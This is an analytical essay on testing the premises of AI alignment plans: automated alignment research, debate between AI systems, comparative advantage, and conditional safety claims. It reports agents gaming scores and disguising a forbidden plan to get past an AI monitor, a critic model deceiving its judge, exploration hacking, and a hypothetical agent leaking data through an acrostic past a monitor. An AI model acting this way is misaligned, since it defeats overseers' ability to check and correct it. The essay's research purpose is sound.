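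Who is right about a given task depends on what happens when a check fails. If an AI system writes a hundred papers and reviewers miss the errors in ten, somebody will probably find those errors later. If the system's work is an argument that its successor is safe to release, one missed error may be enough to cause a disaster.

Someone who claims to have found a security hole in a program can prove it by breaking in, so AI systems that look for flaws are useful even to people who couldn't find the flaws themselves. Leike reports that a model that wrote critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they would have found unassisted. But someone who wants to run the program needs to know that it has no serious holes left, and a list of fixed holes doesn't establish that.

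The critics are right that the general principle is false, and Leike's own exceptions would have been enough to refute it. But the critics haven't shown that alignment research is an exception, or that all of it is.

### Research with a measurable result

The obvious way to narrow the premise is to restrict it to research whose results a test can measure. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI systems, claims only that "some tasks", such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to verify than to solve. Some alignment research also looks much easier to verify than to do. If the aim is to make a model flatter its users less, you can count how often it flatters them before and after the intervention.

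Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of work. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing something harmful). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results with each other but never saw the test questions.

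A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, a model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45 of a gap of 0.60, or 75%. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Closing 75% of one gap and 48% of another gives 60%, but closing 75% of one and none of the other gives zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good overall score by excelling at one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by three standard tests.

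According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. For each failure, the best method also raised the model's score on an extra benchmark hidden from the agents, and these gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to try to bring out bad behaviour. However, the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

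For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. Anthropic's summary is less cautious. It compares the agents' 85% on deception with the humans' 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. Against the best human proposal, the summary puts the agents' advantage at only 20%.

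The researchers also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI monitor would approve it. None of the 39 became a reported method, which is encouraging, though the researchers point out that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

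An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as people might one day have to train systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

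The agents in that experiment also found ways to score well without doing the intended research. On some mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good tests. That seems right, and the narrowed premise can make the work of designing tests easy to overlook. Scoring a method takes little human effort once the test exists, but somebody has to build the test and make sure that a high score shows that the method works.

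The narrowed premise still holds. When the result of the work can be measured, people can already get useful alignment research out of AI systems with a modest amount of checking.

### Does the narrowed premise support the plan?

Some alignment research has no measurable result. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended questions, mostly using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

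The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgment. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents drew large negative conclusions from small experiments, and when AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, they mostly added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. These results cover only two papers, the graders knew an AI system had written them, and newer models may do better.

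The result is better evidence about producing research than about checking it. The graders easily recognised bad work, which is in one way good news for the plan, but they had already spent months on the same questions, and such grading takes days. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether those reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected anything. We would need to see them judge some good papers as well. Neither of these papers looked good, so the result doesn't test the plan's hardest case, which is a paper that looks good but is wrong.

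In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research contains a lot of work of that kind. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and they are most worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about a system that nobody can safely try out in dangerous situations. Researchers can measure whether a model lies less on a benchmark, but they can't measure in the same way whether it would seize power if it had the chance.

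Combining the evidence from several tests also requires judgment. Suppose that each of three tests misses a scheming system one time in ten. If the misses are independent, a scheming system passes all three tests one time in a thousand. If the tests share a weakness, so that any system that passes one passes them all, it passes all three one time in ten. The results might look the same in both cases, and whoever decides whether to release the system has to judge which case applies.

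Human researchers face these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems will make them worse, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people are least likely to notice. The systems may also make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

Leike argues against this kind of pessimism. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, he says, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so research by humans would be in trouble too. That is true, but it shows only that we should hope evaluation is easier. In the same essay, he observes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. This suggests that human researchers already have this problem, at least with conceptual work.

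People may not need to do most of the checking. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes starting with AI systems that do research tasks people can still check, and having each system build and oversee a slightly more capable one. This replaces the premise that people can check the research with the premises that the first system is trustworthy and that its successors remain so. If each handover had a 98% chance of success, the chain would have about an even chance of surviving 34 of them. The essay expresses the hope that systems which follow instructions fairly well will instead build systems which follow them better. That might happen, but the experiments on measurable tasks don't show that it will.

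The narrowed premise therefore supports a smaller plan than the original. People can give AI systems the research that has measurable results, choose the measures themselves, and spend the time they save on questions that need judgment. Wen and colleagues recommend roughly this. If AI systems are to work on those questions too, people need a better way to check the work, for example by having the systems debate each other, or a good reason to trust the systems without checking.

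Some of the research is now worded more narrowly. Anthropic hosts a version of Chen and colleagues' paper titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the other version's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title better describes what the experiment found.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

The premise test also applies to hopes about AI that don't involve a technique. One of these is that AI systems will keep humans around, even if they become better than us at everything, because trade benefits both sides. The economics behind this is sound. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend a day on either of two jobs:

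| | Designs per day | Repairs per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 1,000 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The AI system is better at both repairs and designs. But in the time each takes to do one repair, the AI system could make 10 designs and the person only one. Suppose they agree to trade one repair for five designs. The person spends the day on a repair and ends up with five designs instead of one. The AI system gives up five designs for a repair instead of ten. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it works whenever the two sides give up different amounts of one thing to produce another.

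To conclude from this that humans will be safe, you need a further premise, that a powerful party that can gain by trading with a weaker one will keep the weaker one alive and well. The usual objection is that this premise fails for horses. Tractors and lorries were better than horses at most jobs, but by the same arithmetic horses still had a comparative advantage in some work. If the premise held for horses, their owners would have kept them to do that work. Instead, engines replaced most working horses within a few decades, and many of the horses were slaughtered.

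The reason is that a horse has to eat, and although trade leaves both sides better off than they would be without it, it doesn't guarantee that either side earns enough to live on. In the example, the AI system will never pay more than 10 designs for a repair, because at that price it might as well do the repair itself. If the person's food, housing and energy cost 12 designs a day, no price that the AI system would accept will keep him alive. The AI system might also prefer to take his land and energy, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it only compares trading with not trading. If the land and energy could power a copy of the system for just one hour a day, the copy would do about four repairs in that hour, while the person does one in a whole day.

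An economist might reply that AI systems could make designs so plentiful that everything people need becomes cheap. A person could then live on two designs a day, and his five would make him comfortable. That is possible, provided that AI systems don't bid up the price of the land and energy that people need. But the reassurance then depends on a forecast about prices, which the theorem doesn't provide.

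The best reply is that horses were never trading partners, since they owned nothing and couldn't bargain or go to court. People own land and companies and make the laws, and someone whose labour is worth nothing can still live on rent. This difference suggests a narrower premise, that trade is safe for the weaker party as long as the stronger one respects its property. That is plausible, since retired people live on their savings among younger and more productive workers. But it makes our safety depend on property rights, and whether powerful AI systems would respect those rights, or could be made to, is a large part of what people who worry about alignment want to know.

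## A worked test: debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them

People who can't check an AI system's research themselves might still be able to follow an argument about it between two AI systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that developers train AI systems on such arguments when a question is too hard for people to judge directly. The procedure is a game:

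1. Two AI systems, which can be copies of one model, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them told the most useful truth.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The two systems will usually give different answers, although the rules allow them to give the same one. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answer directly, because training has already penalized answers that an opponent could discredit.

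In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand. The exchange also stays short because each statement answers the one before it, instead of listing everything about Alaska.

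The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in this game. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. This assumption requires less of people than the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it, because another AI system does most of the checking.

### What a weak judge can settle in theory

In the mathematical version of the game, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. On its own, it can answer the questions in P. If an AI system can give it a solution to check, it can answer the questions in NP. It can answer harder questions if a second system can attack the solution, and still harder ones with each further turn. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play lets the judge answer every question in PSPACE,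 the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

For example, suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one must be wrong. She says 15 and 11, but the true counts are 15 and 10. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice must then divide her 11 between 51–75 and 76–100. They continue this way, and after at most seven halvings Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and that one number. The same debate about all numbers of up to 300 digits would take about 1,000 rounds.

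The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is wrong, and with 300-digit numbers his only way to find out may be to count an astronomical number of primes. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Courts and elections

An obvious objection is that the premise proves too much. Opponents in courts and elections attack each other's claims in front of ordinary people. If lying were harder than refuting a lie, the objection goes, these contests would be reliable ways of finding the truth, and they aren't.

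This is a weak objection, because courts and elections lack several features of the game:

| The debate game | Courts | Elections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side chooses what to argue. | A lawyer has to argue for the client. | A candidate has to argue for getting elected. |
| The two sides are about equally able. | One side may have a much better lawyer. | One side may have far more money. |
| One refuted claim is enough to lose. | The jury weighs the whole case. | Voters weigh many issues and may forgive a lie. |
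| The argument narrows to a claim that the judge can check. | The jury often can't check what a witness saw. | Voters can't check what a policy will do. |

So the objection fails the condition that the target argument's premises must also be true of the parallel case. It may also fail the condition that the consequence must be known to be false. Courts make mistakes, but it isn't obvious that they are bad at finding the truth, and voters in an election aren't asked for a true answer.

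Irving and colleagues call human debates a useful analogy because experts in court explain technical matters to juries who know nothing about them. But defenders of debate can't rely much on courts as evidence for it if they also reply that courts are too different to count against it.

Humans also judge both debates between AI systems and debates between people. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and juries are good evidence on whether they do. An objector would have a better case by saying only that people are easily fooled and the judge is a person than by bringing up elections.

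### A lie that neither debater can find

A much stronger objection came from people who were trying to make debate work. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on experiments with people as debaters and judges. After changing the rules to deal with evasive answers, ambiguous statements and other tricks, they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

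They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Mathematicians can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run a test like this on RSA-2048 very quickly.

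Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater says yes, reports the result of such a test and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no factor of X or more.

The smaller of the two primes must be below the square root of RSA-2048, so the dishonest debater can restrict both claims to that range and put X in the middle. The honest debater then knows that exactly one claim is false, but not which one. If he did know, the dishonest debater would split the half containing the prime and ask again. After about a thousand correct answers, the honest debater would have factored RSA-2048. Nobody has a practical way to do that, which keeps RSA encryption secure.

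So if honest debaters could always refute a lie by pointing to the false step, any AI system that can test whether a number is prime could also factor it. Mathematicians haven't proved that factoring is hard, but the objection only requires that the debaters can't do it. The theorem about PSPACE is still true, because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, and such a debater could factor the number. But the objection shows that this assumption matters a great deal.

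The judge can't easily penalize arguments of this kind, because the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument. He can say that the proof about the test has a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it. Spot checks are unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, since every step of the honest one is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. If the dishonest argument has one false step in a million, a thousand random checks have a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

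Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so his failure to find the flaw in his opponent's argument is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. His own proof is not hard to check, so if nobody can find a flaw in it, that is strong evidence that it is correct. But Barnes and Christiano could build arguments with hidden flaws for all the physics questions they were studying, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, and those arguments didn't look suspicious to the judge.

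To defend a false answer F, a debater can pick a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater doesn't need to know which. They then defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

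Honest arguments can look much the same. A physicist may know the answer because she has solved many similar problems, but an argument that a layperson can follow may have dozens of steps, all of which have to be right. In some honest arguments, the honest side could win only if the judge was at least 99% sure of individual steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument.

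### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the lie

Researchers have since tried to narrow the premise in both these directions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

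Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) took the other direction in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their game, the honest side no longer has to find the lie:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims.
3. Bob says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
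4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something that a human can judge.

Alice gains if Bob's later estimates or the human's final verdict show that he was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if they show he was wrong in the other direction.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and splits the range of possible factors in two. Bob replies that exactly one half contains a factor and that each half is equally likely to be the one, which fits his view that the number isn't prime. To beat him, Alice would have to know which half contains the factor, and neither of them knows, so she can no longer benefit from a flaw she can't find herself.

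Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can ensure that lying gains her almost nothing on average, with computing power not too far above hers. This limit on Bob's computing power holds only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time, because their bound on his effort grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim.

However, Bob can use the same method against a correct argument. If Alice's argument is delicate, he can assign slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, and she won't be able to show that he is wrong. So the honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

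The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. If 40 out of 60 studies do, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to produce even a tie. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of disappearing, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 60 steps that all have to be right could have as much as a 60% chance of failing if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 60.

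The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of five, that minimum is 1/4,096 for an argument like the one about the drug and about 1/47,000,000,000 for an argument like the proof. A reward as small as the second would probably be impossible to distinguish from the noise in training.

If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the game rejects it as it would a false one. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it may make the technique much less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgments. That is reasonable for legal evidence or drug studies. But the honest physics arguments from 2020 were long chains in which a single error could be fatal, and people have good reasons to believe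 some conclusions of that kind.

The theorem also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim in her honest argument. An earlier version, the main theorem of a preprint, contained an error that came from its definition of stability. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it.

### A safety case with its premises written out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. The scenario is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs experiments in an offline datacentre, which the developers reset after each run of perhaps 12 hours.

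The sketch has four main premises. Each could turn out to be false in its own way:

| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play. | Developers train Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged, and her reward drops sharply. |
| Debaters close to their best play rarely give wrong answers. | Hidden flaws win debates, or human judges prefer wrong answers to questions whose answers are known. |
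| Errors stay rare while the system is in use and training continues. | The error rate on such questions rises. |
| At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm. | Somebody shows that a few well-placed errors are enough for serious sabotage. |

The test of the first premise comes from the sketch itself and is meant to detect exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A scheming system might avoid making a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to see. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety case of this kind.

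Even so, the sketch improves considerably on the one-sentence premise of 2018. It lists the absence of obfuscated arguments as a separate assumption that depends on stability. A critic can now attack one assumption at a time, and a defender can't answer an objection about the judges by defending the debaters.

The fourth premise limits the sketch to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. The sketch wouldn't cover a decision to release a much more capable successor, although Buhl and colleagues discuss ways to extend it.

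### What experiments have found

In the first experiment in 2018, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels, and one of them had to argue for a wrong answer. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels from a debate. Debate has also helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first clear improvement from training language models to debate. But in all of these experiments, the debaters knew facts that the judge didn't, and they may have helped mainly by passing those facts on.

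Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a harder test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, which could see both the problem and the answer, judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, they ran the procedure without the critic.

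The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Effect of adding the critic, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
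| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small effects could easily be chance. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarizing it. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings can't establish this as a general rule. Their *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds a mathematics task, says the judge has to be above a certain level of capability.

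Leaving out the rebuttals also made no measurable difference. In theory, debate is powerful because the debaters go back and forth until they reach something simple. Here, a single criticism provided almost all of the benefit. That is useful because a single criticism takes less work than a full debate, but it supports giving judges a good critic more than it supports debate.

None of those models was trained to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that did train models this way, on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) A debater called Alice proposed a solution, a second called Bob criticized it, and an AI judge decided whether Alice was right. When the team trained Alice with the judge alone, her rewards kept rising,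 but her accuracy soon peaked and then fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. With Bob present, her accuracy rose higher and then levelled off.

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. As a hypothetical example, if Alice peaked at 60% with the judge alone and 80% with the correct answers, she would reach 69% with debate.

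Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. His job was to attack Alice's solution whether or not it was right. He pointed out real mistakes, but he also used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no length limit on his criticism, he fooled the judge so well that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Lying about a correct solution was apparently easier in those runs than refuting the lie, the opposite of the 2018 premise. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some dishonesty from Bob because they keep only Alice's first answer, but they recognize that limiting what he can say may also suppress good criticism.

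This also weakens one reply to the objection about courts. In the original game, nobody has to argue for something false, but in this one Bob has to whenever Alice is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves compare him to a defence attorney.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate using reading questions. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou argue that training can fail to find an honest strategy even when it is the best one in theory. That may be right, but their experiment is poor evidence for it. The models had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Such a model may well be unable to answer the subclaims in its own argument, in which case the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

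The evidence about judges is mixed too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges. In one setting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance. These results are more encouraging for the original proposal, which had human judges, than for developers who want to use AI judges because people are too slow and expensive.

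These experiments provide little evidence about hidden flaws. Reading questions and competition problems rarely require an argument long enough for both debaters to miss a mistake in it. A prompt in the full paper on the DeepMind experiment limits a debater's visible response to 150 words, which is too short for Barnes and Christiano's thousand claims.

### What the strong objection achieved

The RSA-2048 example forced supporters of debate to change the premise, though it didn't refute debate itself. They could answer the objection about courts by pointing to the rules of the game, but that answer didn't work here, because the dishonest debater was following the rules and the honest one still couldn't do what the premise required. Unlike the objection about courts, the example also showed them what to change, since the rules shouldn't require the honest debater to find a lie he can't find.

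The new premise is that important truths usually have arguments that still work when they contain a few mistakes, and that AI systems can find those arguments. Nobody knows whether this is true, but people can start testing it without more capable AI systems. For instance, physicists could take the physics questions from 2020 and write arguments for the right answers that a layperson can follow and that still support those answers when one or two steps are wrong.

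## Applying the objection to conditional claims

The theorem about debate is a conditional claim, of the form "if A, then B". The RSA-2048 example showed that the theorem doesn't cover real debaters, whose computing power is limited, but it didn't refute the theorem. People who argue about AI often confuse refuting a conditional with showing that its condition doesn't hold.

Claims about safety techniques commonly have the form "if P, then technique T makes the system safe". Suppose a company lets an AI agent send its email, and a second program, the monitor, blocks any message that looks harmful. The company claims that if the monitor reads every message, the monitor makes the agent safe. Here are three things that somebody might discover:

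- The monitor read every message, but the agent leaked the customer list by spelling it out in the first letters of a poem. P was true and the system was unsafe, so the conditional is false.
- If the monitor reads every message, its log must be as long as the mail server's. The server sent 10,412 messages and the monitor logged 9,980, so P is false. The conditional may still be true, but the company can't use it to conclude that its agent is safe.
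- Another company switches its monitor off at weekends, and one Sunday its agent emailed the payroll to a competitor. P was false in that case, so the incident refutes nothing.

Comparing the logs tests the premise, so it can discredit only P. Until someone catches the agent leaking, a critic can attack the conditional only through the reasoning behind it. Suppose the company believes that whoever reads a message can tell whether it is harmful. By that reasoning, a prison guard who reads every letter would never miss a coded one. Guards do miss them, so the company needs a better reason for its conditional, which might still be true. Parallels like this matter most for AI systems that don't exist yet, because nobody can observe a case in which P holds.

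(Logic textbooks usually count "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false, so a company that never switched its monitor on would have made a true claim. Nobody who relies on a safety technique means so little by "if".)

### "A sufficiently capable AI would defeat any safeguard"

A common argument against safety techniques is that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would defeat any safeguard. Critics reply that this proves too much, because it would rule out every current and future technique. Defenders answer that the claim is conditional on a level of capability, so techniques could still work below that level.

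If "sufficiently capable" means "capable enough to defeat any safeguard", the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to expect such a system. People buy locks even though a sufficiently strong burglar can, in the same sense, break through any door.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, discusses a paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues claimed to prove mathematically that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Suppose you had a checker that could determine, for every program, whether it would ever do something unsafe. You could then take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it and then does something unsafe. The new program does the unsafe thing only if the old one stops, so you could use the checker to find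 out whether the old one stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

CSER replies that similar reasoning would make all programs unpredictable, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. The proof rules out a checker that judges every possible program correctly, but engineers only need to judge the program they are about to run. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

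Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that engineers could build one that doesn't. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, and we don't call people unpredictable in principle. That comparison isn't very reassuring, since nobody can guarantee what a person will do. A better answer is that the proof doesn't rule out a checker that never approves an unsafe program, if it may also reject some safe ones. Such a checker might reject nearly everything useful, and CSER warns that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, but these are engineering problems that the proof doesn't address.

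Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about AI, doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He has written that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without one, he expects them to fail because they have little time, only today's techniques, and no second chance after a fatal mistake. The thesis of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is also conditional. It is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die.

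The objection that Yudkowsky rules out every technique therefore fails. He can accept a technique that works on weaker systems, or one invented in 2060. His critics could more fairly complain about the phrase "anything remotely like current techniques". If a new technique counts as "like current techniques" whenever it fails and as different whenever it works, no result could count against the thesis. He and Soares would have to say in advance how different a technique must be from current ones to count as different.

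### Stating the level

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint of this kind in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay partly because critics had told them their work would destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems, so that people could find out in time whether it is wrong. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask the two to produce an unfriendly superintelligence.

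Barnett and colleagues use two parallel arguments of their own. One responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, since many different goals could make an AI system enjoy acting nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anybody. A co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to suspect her without specific evidence.

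This parallel leaves out one of the premises. In the same passage, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers trained the AI "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing", whereas nobody trained the co-worker to bring cookies. A closer parallel would be a shop assistant whose employer makes her smile at every customer. Her smile tells you little about whether she likes you, but it doesn't suggest that she wants to poison you either. If developers can't tell what an AI system wants, it doesn't follow that the system wants something terrible. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about how many of the possible goals would turn out badly.

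The other parallel is about having only "one try". Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the time before an AI system can kill everyone and the time after. People can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it. Barnett and colleagues compare this with genetically engineering humans to be smarter. After many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. Barnett and colleagues think it would be wrong to conclude from this that we would get only one try at making the engineering safe, because we could watch the generations in between and correct our mistakes.

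The trouble with the objection here is that nobody knows whether the unwanted consequence is false. No one has tried this kind of engineering, and a pessimist can agree that the first generation able to overpower everyone else would be new and dangerous. The parallel establishes only a weaker claim, that even if one generation is the first dangerous one, people can still learn a lot from the generations before it.

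How much developers can learn from earlier systems depends on how systems fail. If failures grow gradually, developers will see small disasters before large ones. If a scheming system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, its good record will be misleading. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them. That is good evidence about systems at those levels of capability, but it can't refute a claim about superintelligence or show that the same method will make a superintelligence safe.

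So the optimist's claim about superintelligence is as hard to test as the pessimist's. Each of them has to say which level of capability he is talking about before anyone can tell whether they disagree:

| A supporter says the technique works for | An opponent says safeguards fail against | Do they disagree? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| systems no better than a top human expert | systems that can outwit all of humanity | No. Both may be right. |
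| systems no better than a top human expert | systems better than an average hacker | Yes, and they can test systems between the two levels. |
| "advanced AI" | "sufficiently capable AI" | Nobody can tell. |

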